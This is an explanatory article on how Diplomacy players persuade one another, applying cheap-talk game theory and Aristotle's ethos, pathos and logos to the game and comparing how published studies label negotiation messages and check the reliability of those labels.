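# Ethos, pathos and logos in negotiation games: how players and AI agents persuade in Diplomacy

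## Diplomacy, its talk, and Aristotle's three modes of persuasion

Diplomacy, designed by Allan B. Calhamer, is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe in the years before the First World War. They bargain in private, promise one another help, and then all move at the same time, but nothing binds them to their promises. A player acting alone can take very little from a neighbour who defends, so every player needs to persuade others. Researchers therefore use the game to study trust and deception and to test AI agents that negotiate in ordinary language, such as Meta's Cicero.

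Aristotle held that a speaker persuades through credibility (ethos), the listener's feelings (pathos) or reasons (logos). *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng, 2023) adapted these modes to classify players' messages in Diplomacy, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) later used them to compare human players with language models. Both studies define the modes more narrowly than Aristotle did, and the game differs a good deal from the settings he wrote about.

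### The rules that make talk matter

The map has 34 supply centres, spaces that each sustain one army or fleet. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), six of the powers (England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria and Turkey) start with three centres and Russia starts with four, which leaves 12 unowned. The first player to control 18, a majority, wins. If nobody does, the survivors can agree to share a draw, or the players can stop at a year or hour they chose beforehand and give victory to the largest power. The random assignment of powers at the start is the only luck in the game.

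Each turn represents half a year and begins with negotiation, which lasts 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 before each later one. Players may say anything, at the table or in another room, and may write agreements down, but the rules don't bind them to anything they say or write. Every player then secretly writes an order for each unit, and they reveal their orders together, so nobody can wait to see whether an ally has kept a promise. After each autumn turn, the players count centres, and a power may build units if it has more centres than units but must disband units if it has too few centres.

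Players call their messages "press". *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) uses "full-press" for a game in which players can write to one another privately or to everyone before they move. A no-press game allows no messages. A "stab" is an attack on an ally that breaks an agreement.

### One promise in numbers

Every unit has a strength of 1, and a space holds only one unit. An attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the defence. Players strengthen an attack through support, in which a second unit next to the target gives up its own move and adds its strength to the first. The supporting unit may belong to another player.

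Suppose it is autumn and a German army holds Munich, one of Germany's home centres. France has an army in Burgundy and Italy has one in Tyrolia, both of which border Munich. If France attacks alone, its strength of 1 only equals Germany's, and neither army moves. If Italy promises to support the attack and keeps its promise, France attacks with a strength of 2 and takes the centre.

| Italy's army in Tyrolia | France's army in Burgundy | Attack against defence | Result |
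|---|---|---|---|
| Supports France into Munich | Attacks Munich | 2 against 1 | France takes Munich; the German army must retreat or disband |
| Holds, or moves elsewhere | Attacks Munich | 1 against 1 | Nothing moves |
| Supports Germany in Munich | Attacks Munich | 1 against 2 | Nothing moves |
| Supports France into Munich | Does something else | No attack | Italy's army has spent its turn for nothing |

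A support order has to match the exact move it supports, so France can hardly get Italy's support without telling Italy its plan (plan disclosure). Italy might then pass the plan to Germany, who could support Munich from Berlin. Or, if Italy has a second army in Piedmont, on the French border, it could take an empty Marseilles while the French army is busy with Germany. Even if the Italian army only stays put, France loses a turn and shows Germany that France is an enemy.

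Italy takes a risk too. While its army supports an attack on Munich, it cannot move to defend Venice. If France orders something else, the support has no effect, and an idle Italian army may have been all France wanted. If France keeps its word, it ends the year with another centre and the right to another unit, while Italy has at best a promise of a later favour, which nobody will enforce either.

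A promise can also fail without anyone breaking it. If Austria attacks Tyrolia from Bohemia, the attack cuts Italy's promised support, even if the Austrian army fails to advance. France can tell this apart from a stab only after the players read all the orders aloud. Lying is so ordinary in play that Renegade Game Studios uses a lie to teach a rule about blocked movement. In its example, the Russian player tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia will leave but orders it to hold, so a German army and the fleet behind it cannot move.

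### Why cheap talk can still change what people do

Economists call messages of this sort cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines as costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs. "Costless" means that the words themselves do not change anybody's payoff. Farrell and Rabin argue that such messages can still be useful, even though lying carries no direct penalty, because listeners act on what they hear and a speaker who cares how they act may have good reason to tell the truth.

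In their first example, a firm must give a worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. With high ability, she gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one. With low ability, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. The firm gets 1 for placing high ability correctly, 3 for placing low ability correctly, and 0 for a mistake. Sally has no reason to lie here. A firm that thinks the two abilities equally likely and ignores her will pick the undemanding job and get 1.5 on average, while a firm that listens gets 2. But if Sally with low ability got 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better, she would claim high ability whatever the truth, and the firm would learn nothing from the claim.

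Most of Diplomacy lies between these two cases. Crawford (1998) sets out the general result, from earlier work with Joel Sobel, in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*. When the interests of speaker and listener are directly opposed, messages carry no useful information. As their interests converge, the speaker can convey more, though in deliberately vague terms, and full disclosure requires identical interests. Li and colleagues describe Diplomacy as a zero-sum game, which it is for all the players together but not necessarily for any two of them. France and Italy can both gain from a German loss, so each has a reason to be truthful about Munich but may still keep quiet about Marseilles or Venice.

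Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for statements about what the speaker will do. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker does best by carrying it out.

Two hunters each choose between hunting stag and catching rabbits. If both hunt stag, they get 9 each, and if both catch rabbits, they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. The promise "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter whose partner believes it gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. But it is not self-signalling, because even a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits wants the other to hunt stag, and so get 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise should not be believed. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge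 that the argument is strong but suspect that talking would still help the hunters coordinate considerably.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. Suppose two partners in a joint project get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each partner gets more by slacking, whatever the other does, so promising to work hard gives the speaker no reason to do it.

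Italy's offer of support at Munich could be either kind. If Italy gains more from weakening Germany than from any other use of its army that turn, it is in the position of the stag hunter. If Marseilles is undefended and France could not retaliate, the position is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, and France ought to ignore the offer. France can't distinguish the two cases by the wording of the offer. It can get some idea from the board, but the answer also depends on what Italy wants and has already agreed with others.

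Diplomacy supports honest talk better than these one-off games in one respect, because players can punish a liar from the next turn on. In the basic model that Crawford describes, nobody can. The nearest case in Farrell and Rabin is a pair of rival firms, each of which offers to restrict its output for as long as the other does. The arrangement can last if both firms care enough about future profits, although each would like the other to believe in it even while planning to cheat. Alliances in Diplomacy work in much the same way. Players need help to survive but must eventually win alone, and an alliance weakens once one member gets close to 18 centres and has little to gain from further cooperation.

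Even sincere allies have some conflicting interests. France and Italy, for example, may agree to divide Germany but both want Munich. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) shows that when both sides want to coordinate but each prefers a different arrangement, cheap talk achieves partial but never complete coordination, however small the conflict.

Incentives can explain why a listener might believe a promise, but they often don't settle whether the listener will. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. On their account, a listener starts from the ordinary meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want them believed. Aristotle examines how a speaker can influence the listener's answer.

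### Ethos, pathos and logos in the *Rhetoric*

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* defines rhetoric as the faculty of seeing the available means of persuasion in any given case. Some of these means, such as witnesses and written contracts, exist before the speech, and the speaker merely uses them. The speaker has to construct the others. Diplomacy removes much of the first group, since a written agreement in the game has no more force than a spoken one. Players are left with a public board, a record of past orders and what they can say to each other. Aristotle recognises three modes of constructed persuasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), these probably correspond to the three elements of any speech: the speaker, the listener and the subject.

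Ethos is persuasion through the speaker's character, and it works when the speech makes the speaker seem credible. Aristotle thinks character "may almost be called the most effective means of persuasion", especially where certainty is impossible and opinions are divided. Diplomacy creates that situation because players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. Aristotle also insists that the speech itself must create the impression of credibility, and he excludes what people already thought of the speaker from the art of rhetoric. This restriction fits Diplomacy badly, because by the fifth turn France will judge Italy's assurances in light of Italy's earlier conduct.

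In Book II of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that three qualities make an audience trust a speaker without proof: good sense or practical wisdom (*phronesis*), virtue, and goodwill towards the hearers. He identifies them by asking why people give bad advice. Some advisers lack the sense to form a correct opinion. Others form one but are too dishonest to state it. Still others are sensible and upright but do not care enough about their hearers to recommend the best course. Aristotle holds that these are the only possible causes.

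All three apply when an Italian player urges France to attack Munich. Italy may have overlooked the German army in Berlin, may have seen it and be lying, or may be telling the truth but prefer not to mention that Belgium would be an easier prize. France would want reassurance on all three counts, but Italy can give it without deserving any trust, because ethos requires only that the speaker appear to have these qualities. The studies of Diplomacy treat ethos more narrowly. Jaidka and colleagues, for instance, count talk about plans and other players' moves as ethos because they think players establish their credentials by sharing such things.

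Pathos is persuasion through the hearers' emotions. Aristotle defines emotions as feelings that change people in ways that affect their judgement, and that come with pain or pleasure. A judge who feels friendly towards the accused sees little or no wrong in an act that a hostile judge considers serious. To rouse an emotion, a speaker has to know what state of mind people are in when they feel it, towards whom they feel it, and on what grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition of anger as a painful desire for revenge for an undeserved slight. A player who wants Austria to be angry with Russia must therefore convince Austria that Russia has slighted it without justification.

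In the Diplomacy studies, pathos covers only friendly talk (reassurance, compliments, apologies and banter), whereas Aristotle's emotions also include fear, shame, pity and envy. This narrower pathos is close to ethos, because Aristotle counts goodwill as a source of credibility but explains it in his chapters on emotion. When Italy writes "I would never move on Marseilles", the message may make Italy look well disposed towards France, and it may also put France in a trusting mood. Aristotle's text does not require a reader to classify the message as only ethos or only pathos.

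Aristotle seems to be of two minds about emotional appeals. In the opening chapter of the *Rhetoric*, he compares moving a judge to anger or pity with warping a carpenter's rule before using it, but one chapter later he accepts emotion as a proper mode of persuasion. Scholars have offered several explanations, including clumsy editing and a change of mind. On one reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects to ready-made appeals that distract from the matter at hand but accepts feelings that arise from the facts of the case. By that standard, a player may fairly remind Austria that Russia broke its word last spring, since the reminder bears on what Russia will do next. Flattering Austria would not meet the standard, because it has no bearing on Russia's plans.

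Logos is persuasion through the argument itself, by proving something or seeming to. Aristotle divides it into two forms, the enthymeme and the example. An enthymeme is a short deduction from things the audience already accepts, and it leaves out whatever everyone knows. To show that Dorieus won a crown, a speaker need only say that he won at the Olympic games. A Diplomacy player who says that Germany has 16 centres and must be stopped this year is using an enthymeme, leaving unsaid that 18 centres win the game. An example argues from one case to a similar one. Aristotle's speaker warns that Dionysius wants a bodyguard to become a despot, because Peisistratus and Theagenes both asked for bodyguards and then seized power. Players argue the same way about a neighbour who moves armies to a border and calls the move defensive.

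### A listener who is also a rival

Aristotle wrote about public speeches that advise a political assembly, accuse or defend someone in court, or give praise or blame on ceremonial occasions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these speeches are mostly monologues, whereas dialectic, the philosophers' method of testing a claim, proceeds by question and answer. The speeches also aim at a judgement, often about what other people have done or will do. Aristotle observed that jurors, who decide other people's affairs, give in easily to a speaker who pleases them, while members of an assembly, who have their own interests at stake, are better at guarding against irrelevant talk.

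A Diplomacy player listening to an offer is closer to the assembly member, but has some added reasons for caution. The speaker is competing with the listener for the same 34 centres. Agreement doesn't help the speaker until the listener writes an order to carry it out, and that order puts the listener's own units at risk. The listener can also respond to the offer. France can ask what the Italian army is doing in Tyrolia, demand a favour in advance, or find out what Italy has been telling Germany.

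## How persuasion in dialogue has been classified

Aristotle's modes explain how a speech can persuade. To count them in real conversations, a researcher needs a set of labels and a rule for deciding which sentences get them. Computational linguists devised several such sets for political debates, online arguments, student essays and appeals for money before Jaidka and colleagues devised one for Diplomacy. The researchers broadly agreed on what counts as a reason or an appeal to feeling, but they defined "ethos" differently in almost every study.

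### Aristotle's modes become labels

*Mining Ethos in Political Debate* (Duthie, Budzynska and Reed, 2016) dealt only with ethos. According to Jaidka and colleagues, its method combined grammatical tagging with named-entity resolution (working out whom a phrase refers to) and sentiment analysis (estimating whether the wording is favourable or hostile). Such tools could probably detect ethos in "Russia lied to me last spring", which attacks another player's credibility. They would detect much less in "I'm moving to Tyrolia", which the Diplomacy studies also count as ethos.

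*Analyzing the Semantic Types of Claims and Premises* (Hidey, Musi and colleagues, 2017) applies all three modes to 78 threads from Change My View, a Reddit forum where someone posts an opinion and other people try to change it. The poster awards a "delta" to anyone who succeeds, and half of the threads ended with one. Trained students first marked the claims, which state a position, and the premises, which support a claim. Crowd workers then marked each premise as logos, pathos, ethos or a combination.

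A premise counted as logos if it appealed to reason, such as with facts or relevant examples. It counted as pathos if it appealed to emotion or touched on something the audience could identify with. It counted as ethos if it relied on personal experience, expertise, a title or a reputation, as when someone warns about fracking and adds "I am a chemical engineer". Logos appeared in 44% of sentences, pathos in 29% and ethos in only 3%. Pathos and logos occurred together in 23% of cases in the successful threads and 17% in the others.

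In *Give Me More Feedback*, Carlile, Gurrapadi and colleagues (2018) studied 102 persuasive essays that students had posted online for advice. Each essay already had an argument tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and premises at the bottom. Two annotators marked each supporting claim yes or no for logos, pathos and ethos, then gave the main claim every mode they had found beneath it. Ethos meant an appeal to an accepted authority on the subject. Of 567 supporting claims, 304 used logos, 59 used pathos and 9 used ethos.

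Carlile and colleagues labelled 181 of 185 main claims as logos, so the label could hardly separate good essays from bad ones. They also scored how persuasive each argument was, and logos was weakly correlated with lower scores (-0.16). Specific statements and clear writing were much better signs of a persuasive argument.

Ethos was rare in both collections partly because it required a credential. Reddit users are mostly strangers to one another, and few students can cite an eminent authority on a topic like compulsory music lessons. Diplomacy players have no relevant credentials either, so the game would contain almost no ethos if credentials were its only source, even though players judge each other's credibility every turn.

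### Persuasion as a request

Another group of studies started from requests and looked at what people did to get others to agree. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and randomly chose one person in each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. Four research assistants labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the resulting 1,017 conversations.

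Their scheme has ten strategies. Logical, emotional and credibility appeals look like Aristotle's three modes, except that the credibility usually belongs to the charity. A persuader might point out that Save the Children is highly rated, which says little about the persuader. Four further appeals are more particular to fundraising:

- asking for a small gift before a larger one ("foot-in-the-door");
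- promising to give money oneself ("self-modelling");
- telling a personal story;
- explaining how to donate.

The remaining three strategies are questions about whether the other person knows the charity, what they think of it, and what experience they have of giving. Of the 4,313 sentences, 1,737 were greetings, direct requests for a donation, or other remarks that Wang and colleagues did not count as any of the ten strategies.

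In *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, Chen and Yang (2021) wanted a scheme that would work across several kinds of request. They collected about 108,000 posts from Kiva, a site for interest-free charitable loans, and two Reddit forums, one for requesting free pizza and the other for borrowing money at interest. Annotators labelled a small sample, and Chen and Yang trained a model on these labels, and on whether each request succeeded, to label further sentences.

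Chen and Yang settled on eight strategies. Credibility, evidence and impact call for the reader to weigh what the writer says. Commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity and scarcity let the reader decide by a simple rule, such as helping someone who promises to return the favour. They took this division from psychological theories which hold that people sometimes examine an argument closely and at other times rely on superficial cues.

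Even requests needed different labels in different settings. Credibility was too rare in the pizza posts to keep as a separate category, and reciprocity was too rare on Kiva. When Chen and Yang matched their categories to those of earlier studies, they put Carlile and colleagues' "ethos" under emotion, although in the essays it had meant an appeal to authority. Their own credibility category is closer to what a Diplomacy player needs. One of their examples is a borrower who has already repaid two loans, and a player who has kept two promises can make a similar appeal.

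### Cialdini's principles of influence

Reciprocity, commitment and scarcity are also among the principles of influence popularised by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, which are the main alternative to Aristotle's scheme. Hidey and colleagues list six principles. People tend to return favours (reciprocity) and to act consistently with what they have already said (commitment). They follow what others do (social proof), agree more readily with people they like (liking), defer to experts (authority), and want things more when they may soon be unavailable (scarcity).

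Italy could use most of these on France. It could mention the support it gave France last year, or quote France's earlier promise to move against Germany. It could add that England and Russia have already joined the attack, and that Munich will be much harder to take once Germany has built another army.

Aristotle's modes and Cialdini's principles divide the same messages differently. Aristotle asks whether an appeal works through the speaker, the listener or the argument, whereas Cialdini identifies habits that make a listener comply. Some of the categories roughly match. Jaidka and colleagues connect authority with ethos and observe that studies of pathos often deal with likeability and reciprocity. But Italy's reminder of last year's support could work in several ways, by making France feel grateful, making Italy look reliable, or giving France a reason to expect more help.

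Cialdini's list is useful for Diplomacy because it includes a principle for exchanging favours, which allies depend on. Neither Diplomacy taxonomy has a label for this, so an annotator would have to label Italy's reminder as reasoning or friendliness, and the label counts would not show that a favour was involved. The list is less useful for ordinary planning, because none of its six principles fits a proposal to move from Burgundy to Munich or a question about the army in Tyrolia.

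### Why Diplomacy needed other labels

Jaidka and colleagues first tried existing schemes on a sample of Diplomacy messages. They found that the categories mostly captured pathos, whereas the players were sharing information about the game and guessing what others would do. Earlier research had also concentrated on altruistic requests and sales pitches, and paid little attention to exchanges in which both sides hope to gain.

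Wang and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which aims to change one particular person's attitude or decision, from negotiation, which seeks an agreement from both sides. The distinction is not always sharp in their own data. One persuader told the other participant that if they gave their full 30 cents, "i will have no moral right to donate less". This sounds much like an offer, but it was labelled self-modelling, as though the speaker were only setting an example.

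The difference matters more in Diplomacy. Someone who reads a pizza request can send a pizza or not. When France asks Italy for support into Munich, Italy can ask for something in return, propose a different attack, question France about its fleet, or pass the request on to Germany. Chen and Yang's reciprocity category would cover a promise of later help, much as it covers a borrower's promise to pay 5% interest. But their scheme has no category for a counter-offer or a report of what a third player is planning. The schemes for forum posts and essays cover even less of this talk, because they label only parts of arguments. "Are you moving to Tyrolia?" is neither a claim nor a premise, and Hidey and colleagues left greetings and farewells unlabelled.

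### The two Diplomacy taxonomies

Jaidka and colleagues therefore created five labels. Annotators answer yes or no to each label for each sentence, so one sentence can have several. The examples below come from their paper.

| Mode | Label | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethos | Speaker's move | The speaker's own plans, thoughts and goals | "I am committed to supporting Munich holding" |
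| Ethos | Recipient's move | Proposals for what the recipient should do, counter-offers, and questions about the recipient's plans | "Make sure you don't move Munich so that it can take my support" |
| Ethos | Other player's move | Information about a third player | "He has a serious Austria problem" |
| Logos | Reasoning | Speculation about future moves, justification of a move, and hindsight about past moves | "If you took Marseilles, I would be stronger against England" |
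| Pathos | Friendliness | Personal information, banter, reassurance, greetings, thanks, compliments and apologies | "Ha! So sorry!! I meant that for France" |

Ethos is common under these definitions. Annotators marked 45% of sentences as concerning the recipient's move, 25% the speaker's and 10% another player's. Jaidka and colleagues counted talk about moves instead of requiring a credential, so these figures don't show that Diplomacy players appeal to credibility many times more often than people on Change My View, where the figure was 3%. Reasoning was more common still, at 79%, and friendliness reached 65%.

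Two years later, Li and colleagues adapted this scheme into one with eight tactics. They kept a single label for reasoning, combined the speaker's and recipient's moves into one tactic, and divided friendliness into five. The table's examples for the five pathos tactics come from their instructions to annotators. The other three examples come from players' messages elsewhere in their paper and fit the definitions.

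| Mode | Tactic | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethos | Game-Move | Plans, thoughts and goals about a move by the sender or receiver, including questions and acceptances | "could you support Stp to Moscow?" |
| Ethos | Share-Information | The history of another player's moves, or information gained about them | "England has told me that he will support his army into Belgium" |
| Logos | Reasoning | Speculation, and justification of past or future moves | "It harms Austria, our mutual enemy; it helps you, my only ally" |
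| Pathos | Rapport | Building trust and mutual understanding | "So I'm in a bit of a spot" |
| Pathos | Apologies | Regret or remorse about past moves | "I should've let you know" |
| Pathos | Personal-Thoughts | The speaker's opinions, feelings or inner reflections | "So I'm in sort of a conflicted spot" |
| Pathos | Compliment | Greetings, and praise for the recipient or the recipient's moves | "You are my favorite" |
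| Pathos | Reassurance | Support meant to restore the recipient's confidence | "I promise I'll never let you down" |

Of the five pathos tactics, rapport partly encompasses the other four. The instructions ask annotators whether a sentence builds rapport and then how it does so, through a compliment, reassurance, an apology or personal thoughts. "I won't hold it against you" is given as an example of both rapport and reassurance, and "You're my favorite" as an example of both rapport and compliments. If Li and colleagues' tables show that players who build rapport also reassure each other, some of that overlap comes from the definitions.

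The narrower tactics distinguish acts that friendliness groups together, such as apologizing after a stab and greeting another player. A researcher might well want to know which of these a player used, but how reliably people or models can tell the eight tactics apart is a separate question.

### One message under both schemes

Li and colleagues include a message from Turkey to Russia among their examples of successful persuasion. Turkey had attacked Russia earlier in the game and now wanted an alliance. The researchers find proposals for moves, reasons, rapport (through an apology, reassurance and a personal stance) and some context about third parties in the message, which covers all of their eight tactics except the compliment. The table assigns those features to individual sentences and adds the labels that seem to fit under the older scheme, so both columns involve some interpretation.

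| Turkey's message | Jaidka and colleagues' labels | Li and colleagues' tactics |
|---|---|---|
| "I know I stabbed you before", but the two can work together now | Friendliness | Rapport, Apologies, Reassurance |
| Russia "can go for Warsaw or Moscow" from Ukraine and Galicia, and its army in Budapest can help the one in Rumania take Serbia | Recipient's move | Game-Move |
| Turkey is "the only power who has incentive" to offer a fair alliance | Reasoning | Reasoning, Personal-Thoughts |
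| "Everyone else would just want to use you" | Reasoning, Other player's move | Reasoning, Share-Information |

A few of these labels are applied loosely. On a strict reading, Turkey's admission of the stab would not count as an apology, because Turkey never quite says sorry. The remark about "everyone else" would not count as shared information either, because it contains no information about their moves, only a guess about their motives that suits Turkey.

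Russia's orders followed the proposal closely. Its army in Ukraine attacked Moscow, its army in Galicia moved on Warsaw, and its army in Budapest supported Rumania into Serbia. A Turkish army in Sevastopol supported the attack on Moscow. Li and colleagues take these orders as evidence that the persuasion worked.

The exchange is better evidence of cooperation than of persuasion. Turkey's support order matched Russia's attack, so the two players had probably coordinated. They must also have discussed more than the quoted lines, because Russia had asked Turkey to support an army from St Petersburg, and Turkey supported the one from Ukraine instead. But Warsaw and Moscow are two of Russia's home centres, so Russia may have meant to go there whatever Turkey wrote. The message also contains nearly every tactic on the list, so the outcome doesn't show whether the admission, the plan or the warning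 about everyone else made the difference.

### Two kinds of self-disclosure

Both studies use the term "self-disclosure", but for different things. In Jaidka and colleagues' results, it is a label for the speaker's move and mostly covers the disclosure of plans. Li and colleagues use it to explain why Personal-Thoughts might build trust. Citing a psychological theory of how relationships develop, they suggest that people earn trust by making themselves vulnerable. They mean personal disclosure, which they classify as pathos.

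Revealing a plan and revealing a feeling expose a player to different risks. If France tells Italy about its planned attack on Munich, Italy can use the plan against France. If France says it finds the game stressful, Italy learns something about France but not where its army will be. A result about one kind of disclosure therefore doesn't confirm or contradict a result about the other.

The boundary between ethos and pathos is unclear even in the older scheme. Jaidka and colleagues define ethos as sharing information about one's "thoughts and moves" and pathos as sharing "personal information or thoughts". They count the thought "I think me and England are really on the same page" as a speaker's move, but they count a player's offer to say what they think "in the interest of continued full disclosure" as friendliness. The difference seems to be whether the thought is about the game, but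 nearly all thoughts in Diplomacy messages are.

Some players disclose a plan in order to seem sincere. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, Turkey promises Italy to be "fully honest", then says it will move this turn as if Italy were still hostile. The plan is unwelcome, but Li and colleagues also count the honesty as rapport. The ethos and pathos in the message would be hard to separate. Italy replied by proposing an alliance and withdrew its army from Bulgaria, which Turkey then reoccupied.

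### Proposals, questions and goodwill

A further problem is that Li and colleagues' Game-Move tactic covers both players' moves, so "I'm attacking Munich", "Please attack Munich" and "Are you attacking Munich?" all get the same label. The speaker reveals a plan in the first, asks for a favour in the second and seeks information in the third. If players who make more use of Game-Move do better, the label cannot show whether they benefit from being open, giving good advice or asking plenty of questions.

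Jaidka and colleagues also started with a single label for the speaker's and the recipient's moves. They separated the two when trained linguists redid most of the labels, but even the narrower label for the recipient's move covers both proposals and questions.

It is also unclear why a question should count as ethos. For Aristotle, speakers gain credibility by showing good sense, virtue or goodwill. A player who proposes an attack after spotting that Munich is weakly defended can show good sense and look like a useful ally, but asking what the army in Trieste is doing shows little except curiosity, or perhaps suspicion. The three ethos labels in the older scheme and the two used by Li and colleagues record whose moves a sentence is about, and annotators did not have to judge whether the sentence makes anyone look credible.

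Aristotle treats goodwill as part of ethos, but in both taxonomies the sentences that express it most directly count as pathos. Two of Li and colleagues' examples of reassurance, "I promise I'll never let you down" and "I'd much rather work with you", are clear assurances of goodwill.

Li and colleagues use more than one classification. In a separate analysis comparing the vocabulary of language models with that of human players, they connect apologies and compliments with ethos because such words express affiliation and standing. The same apology can therefore count as pathos in their analysis of tactics and as ethos in their analysis of vocabulary. Either choice is defensible, but a claim that "ethos works better than pathos" could change if someone reclassified a single tactic.

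### Task talk and friendly talk

The labels offer some evidence about how many modes of persuasion there are. Jaidka and colleagues measured whether players who used one strategy also tended to use others. They combined the speaker's and recipient's moves into one category and compared it with reasoning, talk about other players, and friendliness. These first three categories were positively correlated with each other (0.45 to 0.55 pairwise), while friendliness was negatively correlated with all three (-0.45 to -0.61).

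On this evidence, players differ mainly in how much they discuss the task and how much they make friendly conversation, and ethos and logos are not distinct styles. Jaidka and colleagues used this pattern in a model for predicting winners, where they reduced the five labels to two states and assigned every message to one of them.

Logos and ethos most likely went together because ethos was defined as talk about moves, and a player who justifies a move usually has to mention it. For example, "If you took Marseilles, I would be stronger against England" gives a reason and also concerns the recipient's move, so it counts towards both. If ethos had been defined by goodwill and sincerity, it might have gone with friendliness instead.

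A correlation of 0.5 means that one habit accounts for about a quarter of the variation in another, so even within task talk, a player who reasons a lot may still say little about third parties. The sample was also small. Li and colleagues count ten games in this dataset, so it covers at most 70 players.

Friendly sentences can still have substantive content. The friendliness label applied to 65% of the sentences and the label for the recipient's move to 45%, apparently out of the same 5,918, so at least a tenth must have had both labels. In "Sorry I won't be able to cut off Gascony this turn", the player apologizes and also tells an ally what to expect.

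The opposition between planning and banter probably depends on how they are measured. As shares of a player's sentences, more planning tends to leave less room for banter. Raw totals may not show the same opposition. In the much larger collection of games that Li and colleagues studied, players who wrote more used more of every tactic, so a talkative player could score high on both planning and friendliness.

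## Labelling messages and checking the labels

Findings about ethos, logos and pathos in Diplomacy come from counting labels, so labelling errors affect the findings. Jaidka and colleagues had people label sentences, then trained classifiers, programs that learn to assign labels from examples, to label the rest of their messages. Li and colleagues labelled 4,000 games with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to answer yes or no for each tactic. Both groups checked their labels by measuring how often different labellers agreed. But when a tactic is rare, two labellers can agree about nearly every message and still disagree about which ones contain the tactic.

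### From messages to labelled sentences

Jaidka and colleagues started with 13,132 messages from a corpus in which players had marked their own messages as true or false. They split the messages into sentences and dropped any under five words because these gave annotators too little to judge. They then sampled 16,000 sentences from the messages marked as true.

These choices limit what the labels can show. The length rule probably removed a good deal of friendly talk, since a message like "Sorry about that" has only three words. The sample also contains no deliberate lies. A good lie should look much like an honest message, but nobody checked whether annotators label the two alike.

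The first annotators were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States and had at least 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of 80%. After some practice, five workers labelled each sentence for reasoning, friendliness and moves. The speaker's and recipient's moves still shared one label, separate from the label for another player's move.

One of the two measures Jaidka and colleagues used to judge the results was pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of workers who gave the same answer. Five workers make ten pairs, so agreement on a sentence is 60% if they split four to one and 40% if they split three to two.

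The other measure, estimated accuracy, comes from a statistical model that treats the correct label as unknown. The model uses the pattern of answers to estimate how common each label is and how often annotators are right when the correct answer is yes and when it is no. Jaidka and colleagues averaged those two rates, so an annotator who flipped a coin, or who always answered no, would score 0.5. *Annotation, disagreement, and consensus* (2024) summarises the case that Rebecca Passonneau and Bob Carpenter make for such models. They argue that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels.

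To pass, a label needed pairwise agreement of at least 75% and estimated accuracy above 0.65.

| Label | Annotators | Pairwise agreement | Estimated accuracy | Used to train classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Crowd workers | 75.3% | 0.66 | Yes |
| Speaker's or recipient's move | Crowd workers | 81.5% | 0.63 | No |
| Other player's move | Crowd workers | 76.8% | 0.59 | No |
| Friendliness | Crowd workers | 76.5% | 0.58 | No |
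| Speaker's move | Linguists | 73.9% | 0.67 | Yes |
| Recipient's move | Linguists | 73.4% | 0.65 | Yes |
| Other player's move | Linguists | 89.7% | 0.74 | Yes |
| Friendliness | Linguists | 79.2% | 0.65 | Yes |

All four crowd labels reached 75% agreement, but only reasoning also passed on accuracy, even though it had the lowest agreement. Agreement and accuracy can diverge when one answer is much more common than the other, and reasoning appeared in 79% of sentences. If workers recognised reasoning in 90% of the sentences that had it, but noticed its absence in only 42% of those that didn't, and made their mistakes independently, they would agree about 75% of the time and have an average accuracy of 0.66. These match the figures for reasoning, so workers may have been poor at identifying sentences without reasoning even though the label passed.

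For the other labels, Jaidka and colleagues simplified the instructions, separated the speaker's moves from the recipient's and removed about 4,000 near-duplicate sentences. Five annotators with master's degrees in linguistics practised on a pilot set, discussed their disagreements and then labelled 6,000 sentences independently.

Estimated accuracy rose, but agreement on the labels for the speaker's and recipient's moves was only 73 to 74%, below the threshold. Jaidka and colleagues used both labels anyway. This is more defensible than it seems, because the linguists had a harder task than the crowd workers, who only had to notice that a sentence was about one of the two players' moves. Given "I'll support you if you attack Munich", a linguist would have to decide whether the sentence concerns the speaker's move, the recipient's or both.

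An accuracy of 0.65 is still low. If five annotators are each right 65% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 76% of the time. When at least four agree, this rises to about 89%. Jaidka and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers only on labels with at least 75% agreement, which requires four of five annotators to agree. They kept 64.8% of the labels, so the classifiers' scores apply to the clearer cases.

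### Training classifiers on the labels

Jaidka and colleagues tried fifteen methods for each label. The best were small language models from 2019 (ALBERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT), which did better than the much larger GPT-3 on four of the five labels.

Accuracy, the share of sentences a classifier labels correctly, is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, so Jaidka and colleagues also reported F1 for the rarer label. F1 combines precision (how many of the sentences given that label should have it) with recall (how many of the sentences that should have it were given it), and is close to 1 only if both are high.

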